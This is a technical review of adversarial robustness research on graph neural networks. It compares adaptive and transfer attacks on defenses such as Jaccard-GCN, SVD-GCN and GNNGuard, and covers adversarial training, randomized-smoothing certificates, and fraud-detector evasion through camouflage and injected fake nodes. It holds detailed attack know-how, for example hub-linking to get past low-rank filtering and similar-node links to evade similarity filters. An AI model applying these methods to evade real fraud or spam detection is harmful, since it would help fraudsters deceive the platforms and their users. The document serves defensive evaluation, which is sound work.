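*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorts 49 published defenses into categories and finds that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense. The researchers then designed adaptive attacks for seven of the defenses, usually the most cited in their category. They chose all seven before running any experiments, so they could not pick the ones that broke most easily.

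### How the seven defenses work

Jaccard-GCN cleans the graph before training. For each link between two papers, it divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. It deletes the link if this ratio, the Jaccard coefficient, is no higher than a threshold. The defense relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar, because earlier attacks mostly linked dissimilar nodes. But the threshold in these experiments was zero, so the defense kept any link between papers that shared even one word.

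SVD-GCN also cleans the graph first, but uses only the links. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the matrix's strongest patterns (50 in the experiments) and drops the rest. Nettack's changes mostly affect the weaker patterns, so dropping them should remove much of the attack.

ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix while training a GCN. It starts from the given graph and alternates between adjusting the GCN's weights and the strength of each link. Its loss penalizes classification errors. It also penalizes graphs that differ a lot from the original, link dissimilar nodes, have many links, or have a high-rank adjacency matrix.

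GNNGuard changes the GCN rather than the graph. Before each layer, it compares the current representations of every pair of linked nodes. It ignores links whose nodes have a cosine similarity below 0.1 and, among the rest, gives more weight to links between more similar nodes. Part of each weight carries over to the next layer.

RGCN (Robust GCN) represents each node by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance V for every feature. It multiplies each feature by e^(−γV), where γ is a constant, so uncertain features have less influence on neighboring nodes.

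During training, GRAND deletes all the features of randomly chosen nodes, averages the remaining features across neighbors up to several steps away, and passes the averages to an ordinary neural network. It repeats this several times and penalizes differences between the resulting predictions, which discourages the model from depending on any single node.

Soft-Median-GDC first replaces each node's links with its 64 strongest connections, including indirect ones. It then gives less weight to neighbors far from the neighborhood's median. In the averaging example, two links to nodes scoring −2 were enough to turn three scores of +1 into a negative average. If the weights instead shrink exponentially with distance from the median, the average is still about 0.90 after two such links. The attacker needs a third link, which makes half of the scores −2. The median then lies midway between the two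 values, so all the scores get equal weight and the average drops to −0.5.

### Designing an attack for a defense

An attacker can begin with checks that take little compute, such as reusing edge flips that worked on a similar model. Against a single target node, he can try every possible edge flip at the target or its direct neighbors, keep the most damaging one, and repeat. This brute-force search needs no gradients, can be used against any defense, and was often the strongest attack on single nodes.

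Gradient attacks take more care, because a defense can make its gradients unreliable without being robust. A hard threshold can hide the effect of an edge that would help the attacker, and dividing by tiny numbers can make gradients explode. The attacker therefore searches for edges using a copy of the defense with these parts removed or smoothed, then tests them on the original. This problem was already known from work on images, where Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses in 2018 and broke the seven that relied on obscured gradients.

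Jaccard-GCN, which deletes edges between nodes with little word overlap, took about half an hour to break. An attacker only has to avoid edges that the filter would delete. The edges found this way joined nodes of different classes about as often as those in attacks on an undefended GCN, so word overlap was a poor way to recognize harmful links.

SVD-GCN took about three days. Attacks designed for a GCN waste their budget on edges that the approximation filters out, and the approximation's own gradients are too unstable to guide a search. The attacker instead estimates how much of each new edge will survive. For every node i, he computes

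P_ii = Σₖ vₖ(i)²

where vₖ(i) is the node's entry in the k-th of the r strongest eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. P_ii lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change at node i the approximation keeps. An edge between i and j gets the average of the two nodes' values:

W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj) / 2

The attacker then replaces the low-rank approximation, LRA, with

LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W

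where δA contains his edge flips and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The first term doesn't depend on the flips, so he needs gradients only for the second, which is a simple multiplication. This assumes that the flips hardly change the directions of the main eigenvectors, which turned out to be true in practice.

The values of P_ii add up to r, the number of patterns. With 50 patterns and the 2,485 nodes of Cora ML, they average about 0.02, so a typical new link would keep only 2% of its strength. But the eigenvectors have a few large entries, most likely at nodes with many links. If two such nodes have P_ii values of 0.9 and 0.7, a link between them keeps 80% of its strength. The adaptive attack on SVD-GCN did connect nodes of very high degree.

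On Cora ML, an attacker who knew the defense cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% by poisoning 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% by changing 5% of them after training. Random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. SVD-GCN's developers had tried their own adaptive attack, which did less damage even though it could make fractional changes throughout the matrix.

Attacking ProGNN successfully took several techniques. Edges found by attacking one trained copy worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed, so the attacker trained several copies with different seeds and picked one at random for each step of projected gradient descent. The attacker also left out the penalty that favors simple graphs, because the penalty slowed training and blocked some of the gradients. Meta-PGD, which accounts for the defender's training, started from a graph already poisoned for a GCN. Attacks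 on GRAND had to start from a graph poisoned for ProGNN, because one poisoned for a GCN was not enough.

Ordinary gradients worked against RGCN, so the attack needed little adaptation. Against GNNGuard, the successful attacks linked nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual. An attacker who assumes that every harmful link joins dissimilar nodes would miss these attacks.

### How much robustness was left

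To compare defenses without choosing a single budget, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* takes the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget b and draws a curve c(b) through these values. For global attacks, the score is the area between the curve and the accuracy a of a neural network that ignores the graph:

RAUC = ∫ ( c(b) − a ) db, from b = 0 to b₀

Here b₀ is the budget at which the defended model and the graph-free baseline become equally accurate. Beyond b₀, the defender would do better to ignore the links. The baseline also prevents a defense from scoring well just by ignoring the links, since such a model would withstand every edge attack but score zero. For attacks on single nodes, the score is the whole area under the curve for budgets up to twice the target's degree.

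Adaptive attacks lowered these scores, which measure area rather than accuracy, by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from an undefended GCN. For example, suppose the graph-free network is 65% accurate, and a defended model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 85% to 65% as an attacker changes up to 10% of the edges. If a better attack lowers its accuracy to 65% by changing only 6% of the edges, the area shrinks by 40%.

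Almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended GCN under global attack, and most of the others did about as well as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their developers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop Soft-Median-GDC, so they had an interest in its result, but it was less robust under their new attacks than they had previously estimated.

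The comparison was fair to the defenses. The researchers tuned both the defenses and the GCN for robustness, and most became more robust than with their original settings. Attacks on GCNs have also been refined for years, so a stronger future attack is more likely to lower the defenses' scores than the GCN's.

The main experiments covered only two citation graphs, each with fewer than 2,500 nodes. A single run on the much larger arXiv graph tested Cosine-GCN, a version of Jaccard-GCN for non-binary features. Cosine-GCN showed some robustness to a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a GCN under an adaptive attack.

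In 15 of 16 comparisons on Cora ML, the strongest global attack on a model was the one designed for it. The researchers published their altered graphs as a first test for new defenses. A defense that fails the test has a clear weakness, but passing is only weak evidence that it is robust. SVD-GCN, for example, would pass part of the test if the graphs designed to attack it were left out.

### A benchmark of attackers who don't know the defense

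Ngo and colleagues tested graph defenses on a much larger scale, with 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to choose each model's settings. The benchmark covers seven attacks, nine defenses and six graphs. The attacker usually trains an ordinary GCN as a surrogate and changes one to five edges per target. Every target is a node that the victim model classified correctly before the attack.

GNNGuard was the best defense on the three homophilic graphs. After one edge change, it misclassified an average of 5.01% of targets under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning. With five changes, the average over both settings rose to 17.6%. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one change in the evasion setting. L¹D-RND is a simple baseline that chooses edges partly at random.

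| Attack | GCN, Cora | GNNGuard, Cora | GCN, Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 24.9 |
| Fast gradient | 27.9 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 29.3 | 6.8 | 47.7 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 69.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 52.0 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 13.3 |

These results are compatible with the 2022 study because the attackers are different. Ngo and colleagues studied how a defense performs when neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and they excluded attacks tailored to a defense's core mechanism. Their low figure for GNNGuard shows that it withstands edges chosen to fool a GCN, but not how it would do against an attacker who looked for links between similar nodes.

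They ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD on only two defenses, ElasticGNN and RGCN, and saw little difference between it and the transferred version. On Cora, with two changes per target, the adaptive version fooled RGCN on 49.3% of targets and the transferred version on 58.0%. An attacker who knows the defense can also use the transferred edges, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well as the transferred one. The adaptive search was probably too weak to show how robust RGCN is.

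How much an attacker can find out determines which study is more relevant to a real system. An attacker is unlikely to know the exact weights, and the attack on ProGNN, for example, required training several copies of the defense. But to get past a similarity filter, an attacker may only need to guess that the system uses one. I would give more weight to the adaptive results for a defense this simple and well known.

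### Which nodes the attacker targets

Most earlier tests chose targets the way Nettack's developers did, selecting some nodes by how confident the model was about them and others at random. Ngo and colleagues also included the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. Adding these nodes lowered the attacks' success rates on undefended models by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 15 points on Pubmed.

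Nodes with more links were much harder to attack. On Cora, the average misclassification rate across three leading attacks fell from 88% for nodes with one link to 61% with five, 31% with ten, and 6% with 14. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations overstated how fragile graph models are.

The 2022 study did not find high-degree nodes safer when the budget grew with the target's degree. An attacker allowed to change as many edges as the target had links succeeded about as often on nodes with five links as on nodes with one. The benchmark instead gives every target the same budget, which is large for a node with one link and small for a node with 15. High-degree nodes are therefore safer only if each change takes the attacker real effort or resources. Some apparent successes on nodes with one or two links may also be cases where the attack changed the node's correct label.

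Attack success also depended on the victim model's settings. Choosing them on validation data, as a careful developer would, changed attack success by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19. This usually made the models more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes made them more robust on Pubmed.

### When linked nodes are normally different

On heterophilic graphs, many genuine links join dissimilar nodes, so similarity filters tend to remove them. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard removed every edge. No attack could then change a prediction, so its misclassification rate was 0%. A network that ignores the graph would have the same rate, but it would get zero on the area score from 2022.

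The benchmark is inconsistent about what such low rates mean. Its main text says that defenses work better on heterophilic graphs, but its appendix describes a drop in GRAND's misclassification rate from 19.1% to 3.3% as a deterioration. The rates alone aren't enough to decide which description is right, because they count only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. A defense can achieve a low rate by hardly using the links, even if this makes it less accurate overall.

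Against undefended models, Nettack was the strongest attack on homophilic graphs but the second weakest on heterophilic ones. On Squirrel, another network of Wikipedia pages, with one change, Nettack fooled a GCN on 1.9% of targets, while PR-BCD fooled it on 69.9%. A defense tested only with Nettack could therefore look very robust on Squirrel even if it added no protection.

### Large graphs and a simple baseline

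On the arXiv graph, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit, and only against two undefended models. Fast gradient attacks and projected gradient descent ran out of memory. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence about defenses on graphs this large, and many social networks are far larger.

SGA was the strongest of the three attacks. With five changes per target, it fooled a GCN on 58.7% of targets under evasion, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues had found the opposite on the same graph, but they let PR-BCD use the real model's gradients, while in the benchmark it had only a surrogate. The two studies also used different budgets and targets, so the surrogate may not explain the whole reversal.

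The third attack was L¹D-RND, the naive baseline that Ngo and colleagues introduced. It needs no surrogate model or gradients. Each change adds or deletes an edge with equal probability. To add one, the attack draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most connections. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbors and disconnects the one with the largest total of feature values, summed over that neighbor and its own neighbors.

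This baseline was the weakest attack on undefended models of homophilic graphs. That makes sense for a GCN, which gives well-connected neighbors little weight. But against defended models, the baseline did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Its rank varied a lot between defenses, from strongest in 26 of 30 settings against GRAND to weakest in every setting against Jaccard-GCN.

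The baseline also ranked second against GARNET, which, much like SVD-GCN, rebuilds the graph from the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix. The adaptive attack on SVD-GCN worked by linking hubs, whose links survive this kind of filtering, so the baseline may have exploited the same weakness by accident. Ngo and colleagues also suspect that links to hubs explain much of the baseline's success. If choosing edges partly at random does more damage than an optimized attack, the optimized attack must be far from the worst case for that defense.

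### Adaptive tests of newer defenses

The benchmark includes nine defenses, none newer than 2024. Only two of them, from 2019 and 2021, faced an adaptive attack. RUNG, one of the defenses from 2024, faced only transferred attacks in this benchmark.

*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defense, splits each node's features into three separate representations and, in each one, filters out neighbors whose similarity to the node is unusually low or high. It then assigns each class a sphere around the average representation of its labeled nodes. The model gives no class to a node outside every sphere and flags it as doubtful.

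Cui and colleagues tested their defense, GJDNet, against random edge changes, Nettack and a global attack called Min-Max, which alternates between improving the attack and retraining the model. They don't describe adapting any of these attacks to GJDNet. After Min-Max changed 25% of Cora's edges, GJDNet was 77.7% accurate and a GCN was 73.9% accurate. Without an attack, the figures were 85.6% and 83.3%, so more than half of GJDNet's lead under attack existed without one. We can't tell from one paper how common it still is to leave out adaptive tests.

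The omission matters because the Min-Max test could miss a weakness in GJDNet like the one it missed in SVD-GCN. In the same Min-Max experiment, SVD-GCN's accuracy was 74.1% with 25% of the edges changed, slightly higher than the GCN's. The 2022 study's adaptive attacks had cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% or less by changing at most 5% of the edges, on a graph with the same number of nodes, edges and features.

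## Which protections for graph models rest on stronger evidence?

Most of the defenses in the previous section try to recognize or dilute harmful edges. Adversarial training instead attacks the model while it learns. At each step, the defender searches for the edge flips that most damage the current model, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model classifies the altered graph correctly:

min over θ of max over G̃ in B(G) of Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(G̃)ᵢ, yᵢ )

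B(G) is the set of graphs within the attacker's budget, and the sum runs over the labeled nodes. This approach is one of the few that have remained effective for images, but the early results on graphs were misleading.

### Why the early results misled

Xu and colleagues, who adapted projected gradient descent to edges, also used it for adversarial training in 2019. They tested in the transductive setting and added self-training, in which a first model predicts the missing labels from the clean graph and a second model then trains on all the nodes. But the unlabeled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model is trained on clean-graph predictions for the same nodes it is later tested on.

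Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora and found that most of the robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could make a GCN less robust. They then trained a more flexible model, GPRGNN, against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained. The model's accuracy stayed almost constant however heavily they attacked it, because it had memorized which predicted label went with each paper's words without learning anything useful about new papers.

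### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments in the inductive setting, with the test nodes left out of the training graph. They kept GPRGNN, which computes class scores H from each node's own features and then mixes them over larger and larger neighborhoods:

softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H )

Â is the normalized adjacency matrix from the GCN formula, and the term with Âᵏ adds information from nodes up to k links away. A GCN mixes neighbors in a fixed way, but GPRGNN learns the coefficients γ, so training can change how much it relies on nodes at each distance. If γ₀ is 1 and the rest are 0, the model ignores the links.

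That nearly happened on a small social network when the attacker had only a budget for the whole graph. The model became robust by hardly using the links. To prevent this, the researchers developed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also limits the changes to each node. After each gradient step, the attacker considers the candidate flips from strongest to weakest and accepts each one only if it fits within what remains of the overall budget and the budgets of both nodes. On most graphs, each node's limit is half its degree, rounded down, so a node with five links can get two changes. A node with one link can't get any, although changes elsewhere can still affect it.

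The table shows accuracy on Citeseer in percent, under an attack budget of 25% of the test nodes' links. Adversarial training used the LR-BCD attack.

| Model | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

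Under the LR-BCD attack, adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy by 10.9 points, and switching to GPRGNN without adversarial training raised it by 5.5. Doing both raised it by 24.8, with no loss of clean accuracy compared with a GCN. Adversarial training therefore seems to work well because of GPRGNN's learnable filter.

The gains held on other graphs, including Squirrel, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. Each cell shows accuracy before and after an LR-BCD attack with the same budget.

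| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 → 48.5 | 83.5 → 57.0 | 83.3 → 74.4 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 → 52.8 | 78.8 → 54.0 | 80.5 → 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 → 35.4 | 72.8 → 49.7 | 73.3 → 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 → 15.8 | 40.0 → 28.4 | 37.8 → 33.8 |

This is better evidence than most graph defenses have, because the attacks used the defended model's gradients. However, training and testing used the same family of attacks, so a different kind of search might find more damaging changes. The results are averages over only three random splits. LR-BCD is also a mild attack on sparse graphs because it limits the changes at each node. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, so the attacker can change at most one edge at each of them.

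The robustness carried over when the budget rules changed. On Citeseer, GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD reached 64.3% accuracy under that attack, compared with 60.9% for the version trained against LR-BCD. Under LR-BCD, the same two models reached 68.5% and 70.1%, respectively. On the much larger arXiv graph, adversarial training doubled the number of edge changes needed to push accuracy below that of a network that ignores the links.

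### A formula for the worst change to features

Adversarial training is expensive because it runs an attack inside every training step. For changes to features, Mafi and colleagues propose replacing this search with a formula. Their "separation principle" says that the most damaging change to the feature matrix is

ΔX* = √b · ( s / ‖s‖ ) · wᵀ

where b limits the sum of squared changes. The vector s has one entry per node, the square root of its degree (counting its link to itself). The vector w is the combination of features to which the model's weights respond most strongly. The graph alone therefore determines how to spread the changes over the nodes, and the weights alone determine which features to change. A node of degree 100 gets five times as large a change as a node of degree 4.

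The degrees matter because averaging over neighbors usually weakens a pattern of changes, as increases at some nodes cancel decreases at others. In a connected graph, only the pattern s keeps its full strength after averaging, however many layers the model has.

The proof assumes a model without the ReLU step, like Nettack's surrogate, and an attacker who can change every node's features by fractional amounts, within one overall budget, but can't change the edges. "Most damaging" means the largest shift in the model's scores, which need not cause the most errors.

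On a real GCN, the changes computed from the formula were not the worst case. They lowered accuracy by 57.4 points on Cora-ML and 43.7 on Pubmed, while projected gradient descent with the same budget lowered it by 76.2 and 64.1. Both parts of the formula mattered, since replacing either with random values cut the damage by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features. Changes computed for a GCN did almost the same damage to four other architectures on these graphs, but only 21% to 69% as much as to the GCN on graphs with binary features.

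On average, the formula beat projected gradient descent on three small heterophilic graphs of web pages. But Mafi and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of these graphs' normalized adjacency matrices is about 2.2 to 2.3. The proof depends on this eigenvalue being exactly 1, as it always is for an undirected graph, so the theorem doesn't seem to explain these results.

SepAT, the defense based on the formula, penalizes the model if its output changes when the features move along ΔX* or in the opposite direction. Under the formula's own attack, it raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on Pubmed. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points. SepAT was tested only against the attack used in its training, although the same paper included a stronger one. I consider it a training method that takes little compute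 but still needs a proper test.

### Certificates

A robustness certificate proves that a prediction is safe from every attack within a given budget, which a failed attack doesn't prove. Early graph certificates worked for only a few kinds of model, but *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) presents one that works for any model, because it needs only the model's outputs.

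In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each missing one with probability p₊. The model classifies the target node in every copy, and the most common class becomes the prediction. An attacker has to change the outcome of this vote, but changing a few edges can shift the vote by only a limited amount.

The guarantee is easiest to derive if the noise only deletes edges. Suppose the correct class gets a share p of the votes on the clean graph, and the attacker adds r edges. With probability p₋ʳ, the noise deletes all of them, and the copy looks as if the attack had never happened. The correct class therefore keeps at least this share of the votes:

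p · p₋ʳ

It still wins if this is more than half. If p is 0.99 and p₋ is 0.8, three additions are safe but four are not, because 0.99 · 0.8³ is about 0.507 and a fourth factor of 0.8 brings it below half.

Now suppose the attacker deletes r edges. In a share p₋ʳ of the copies of the clean graph, the noise had already deleted the same edges. In the worst case, all the wrong votes came from those copies, so after the attack the share of wrong votes is at most

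(1 − p) / p₋ʳ

With the same numbers, this stays below half for up to 17 deletions, so the same noise protects against 17 deletions but only three additions. To protect against more additions, the noise must also add some edges, so that the vote on the clean graph already includes copies that contain the attacker's links.

However, the rates for deleting and adding edges can't be equal. A graph has far more missing edges than existing ones, and adding 1% of the missing edges to Cora-ML would give each node about 28 random links, compared with six real ones. But a rate of 1% for both is too low to guarantee much. The correct class would need about 99.5% of the votes to be safe from one added or deleted edge, and 99.995% to be safe from two. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete edges often and add them very rarely.

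For both kinds of noise, the guarantee is calculated for the worst model that would still get a share p of the votes on the clean graph. The calculation groups the noisy copies by how many of the attacker's r edges the noise has flipped. This gives only r + 1 groups, however large the graph is, so the calculation is fast. The vote takes longer because it uses a million copies, but certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. The vote shares are estimates, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

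The same method can protect a node's features. For Cora-ML, the table shows how many word changes the method could guarantee protection against, averaged over all nodes. The first row uses an older method with a single rate.

| Share of present words deleted | Share of missing words added | Guaranteed deletions | Guaranteed additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
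| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Edges were harder to certify than words, and added edges were the hardest. This is a serious limit because attackers can usually add edges more easily than delete them. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate against deletions is still useful after an attack. If the attacker added five edges, deleting those five restores the clean graph, so a certificate for five deletions means the smoothed model gives the same answer on the clean graph.

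Gosch and colleagues used this certificate to check their adversarially trained models. On Citeseer, GPRGNN was correct and provably safe from three added edges on 69.1% of nodes, and from five deleted edges on 69.8%. The figures for a smoothed GCN were 1.7% and 4.8%. However, the smoothing noise deleted 60% of edges and added 1% of missing ones. In a graph of 2,000 nodes, that adds about 20 random links per node, far more than the real ones. With this noise and no attack, the adversarially trained GPRGNN was still 72.3% accurate, only 1.4 points less than without smoothing, so it must have got most of these answers from the papers' words. High certified accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model can use links safely.

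These guarantees cover only evasion attacks. The same argument works in principle for poisoning if each vote comes from a separate model trained on its own noisy copy of the data, but a million votes would then require a million training runs. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies certificates for poisoning.

### Limiting the pull of outlying neighbors

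A defender can also change the averaging itself. Soft-Median-GDC does this but doesn't completely remove the influence of outlying neighbors. RUNG, which Hou and colleagues published in 2024, uses "unbiased" aggregation meant to filter them out better.

In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, a broad comparison by Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), RUNG did well against changed edges but was much more vulnerable to changed text. The main results use transfer attacks, as does Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. They support RUNG against an attacker who doesn't know the defense, but they can't show how it would do against one who designs edges to get past its aggregation, since SVD-GCN also looked good in tests with transfer attacks.

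### Graph networks and language models on text

Lei and colleagues compared ordinary graph networks, defended ones and language models on ten graphs whose nodes carry text, including citation networks, social networks and online shops. The graph networks read the text with the RoBERTa encoder, and the language models used Mistral-7B. One of the language models, SFT-neighbor, is fine-tuned to classify a node from a prompt containing the node's text and information about its neighbors.

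In the evasion tests, the attacker changed 20% of the edges. SFT-neighbor withstood this better than most defended graph networks. GNNGuard, which filters links by similarity, also ranked near the top, higher than in earlier tests with simpler text features. But the attacker had chosen the edge changes to fool a GCN that used bag-of-words features. Lei and colleagues' own tests of TextFooler, an attack that replaces individual words, show that an attack can be much less effective when the model uses a different text encoder from the one it was designed for. A GCN on Cora was 57.3% accurate with the encoder that TextFooler targeted and 87.4% accurate with RoBERTa.

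The ranking nearly reversed when the attacker rewrote the text of 40% of the test nodes. Plain GCNs held up well, while GNNGuard, RUNG and SFT-neighbor did badly. The researchers call this a trade-off between robustness to text and robustness to structure, because relying more on text can protect a model from bad links but leave it more exposed to bad text. The balance also depends on the data. Changed edges did little harm to the more robust models on Pubmed, where the text alone is very informative, but the same models lost much more accuracy on graphs of products from online shops, where the links matter more.

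Part of this trade-off comes from how the test defines the right answer. The attacker asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each text so that it no longer belonged to its original class. If the rewritten text of a paper on neural networks describes a different topic, a model that changes its prediction may well be right, but the test counts this as an error. The result is still relevant to fraud detection, where a fraudster may rewrite a profile to hide what the account is.

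Poisoning gives clearer evidence against the language models. When the attacker replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes, SFT-neighbor's accuracy on Citeseer fell by 25%, while most graph networks lost 5% to 10%. The attacker did not change the test papers, so these were real mistakes. A graph network can still use the intact text of neighboring nodes, but a language model trained on mismatched texts and labels has less reliable information to use.

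Poisoned edges also hurt SFT-neighbor more than edges changed after training do. The models that did best against poisoning, including GPRGNN, learn from more distant neighbors as well as direct ones. Using a validation set, an ordinary training precaution, helped too. On Cora, an attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.9% to 61.3% without a validation set, but only to 70.3% with one.

Adding random noise to the language models' training data helped against changed edges or changed text, depending on the noise, but never both. Lei and colleagues therefore built SFT-auto, which first tries to detect what the attacker changed. They fine-tune the language model on normal nodes, on nodes with text from another class, which it learns to label as attacked, and on nodes with no text, which it learns to classify from their neighbors. When SFT-auto flags a node's text, it discards the text and classifies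 the node from its neighbors. If it doesn't flag the text but more than half of the neighbors have a cosine similarity to the node below 0.5, it removes those neighbors.

SFT-auto had the most balanced results against the two kinds of attack. Replacing its language model with a GCN made the system far worse at detecting altered text, so the language model's ability to process text clearly helps. But the training examples resemble the text attack in the test, since both replace a text with one from another class. The rule for links, like GNNGuard, is weak against harmful links between similar nodes.

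## How do fraudsters, spammers and fake accounts hide from graph-based detectors?

Researchers tested most of the attacks so far on citation graphs, where few authors have a reason to mislead a classifier, but fraudsters and spammers do have a reason. The table shows how fraud and spam detectors represent their data as a graph and what an adversary can change.

| Data | Nodes | Typical links | What the adversary controls |
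|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Reviews or reviewers | Same author, or same product and star rating | His own accounts, and what he posts and when |
| Payments | Transactions | Same device | His own devices and transactions |
| Social accounts | Accounts | Friendship, or following each other | Links among his own accounts (other links need the other user's consent or a hijacked account) |
| Network traffic | Computers | Connections between them | The connections that hijacked computers make |

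An adversary often can't choose links one at a time, as an attacker can in a citation graph. For example, if a detector links all reviews that give a product the same star rating, a spammer's five-star review will be linked to every other five-star review of that product.

### Camouflage in review data

*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to hide. Feature camouflage makes a fake node's own features look normal, as when a spammer adds special characters to a review to get it past a text filter. Relation camouflage connects the node to honest ones, as when a spammer also posts ordinary reviews or connects to reputable users. Both descriptions come from earlier studies of how spammers behave, and neither trick requires the spammer to compute anything.

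The paper's evidence consists of statistics from two datasets. One has 45,954 Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants, 14.5% of which Yelp had filtered out as spam. The other has 11,944 people who reviewed musical instruments on Amazon. Dou and colleagues label a reviewer fraudulent if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", which is a weak sign of fraud.

On Yelp, only 5% of the reviews linked to a spam review by product and star rating were also spam. The share would be around 14.5% if links had nothing to do with class, so spam reviews are linked to honest ones unusually often. Dou and colleagues read this as successful camouflage, but the figure doesn't show that anyone planned it. A few popular products with mostly honest reviews could produce the same figure, because popular products account for a large share of the links.

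Comparing raw features didn't help to pick out the spam. Reviews by the same author had an average similarity of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reviews of the same product in the same month had 0.79. But 90% of neighbors linked by author were in the same class, compared with only 5% of those linked by product and month.

### How CARE-GNN selects neighbors

Dou and colleagues' model, CARE-GNN, therefore learns from labeled examples which nodes count as similar. A small classifier gives each node a suspicion score s between −1 and 1, and the similarity of nodes v and u is

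1 − | s(v) − s(u) |

For each type of link, the model keeps the most similar fraction p of a node's neighbors and averages over them. Suppose a fake review scores 0.8 and its four neighbors score 0.7, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.5. Similarity is 1 minus the difference between two scores, so the neighbors' similarities are 0.9, 0.8, 0 and −0.3. With p at 0.5, the model keeps the two suspicious neighbors, which score 0.7 and 0.6.

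The share p starts at 0.5 and changes by 0.02 after each round of training. It increases if the known frauds' average distance to their selected neighbors has fallen, and decreases if that distance has risen. Once the increases and decreases nearly cancel out over ten rounds, p stays fixed.

The table gives the AUROC in percent, where 50 is no better than guessing. All models trained on 40% of the labels. GraphConsis is an earlier fraud detector that also selects neighbors, but by their features.

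| Model | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 52.5 | 74.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 54.0 | 75.3 |
| GraphConsis | 62.1 | 85.5 |
| CARE-GNN | 75.7 | 89.7 |

Selecting neighbors clearly helped on Yelp, where a GCN was barely better than guessing. On Amazon, the small classifier alone did about as well as the full model, so the links added little.

These tests included no attack, and the filter depends on the accuracy of the small classifier. If feature camouflage lowers the fake review's score from 0.8 to −0.3, the two honest neighbors become the most similar to it. The filter then drops the suspicious neighbors, which makes the review look even more honest.

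### Fraud groups that add fake nodes

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, later attacked the fraud detectors CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA. In their scenario, a gang adds fake nodes so that all of its fraudulent nodes pass as honest. Their data include Yelp reviews, news articles that share several Twitter users, and medical insurance claims from an anonymous company. The frauds are real cases, but Choi and colleagues formed the gangs by grouping cases with shared metadata or links.

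Most injection attacks add fake nodes one at a time. Choi and colleagues' attack, MonTi, generates them all at once with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes descriptions of the gang's nodes and some of the nodes around them, plus a random starting point for each fake node. It produces features for each fake node and a score for every possible link. Each fake node gets one link to the gang, and then the highest-scoring links are added up to the attack's limit, whichever nodes they connect. The attacker trains MonTi against a surrogate for the detector.

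The table shows the percentage of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack, with a GCN as the surrogate.

| Detector | Yelp reviews | News articles | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 29.8 → 55.6 | 48.0 → 88.4 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 59.1 → 94.2 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | 28.0 → 29.6 | 21.7 → 41.3 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

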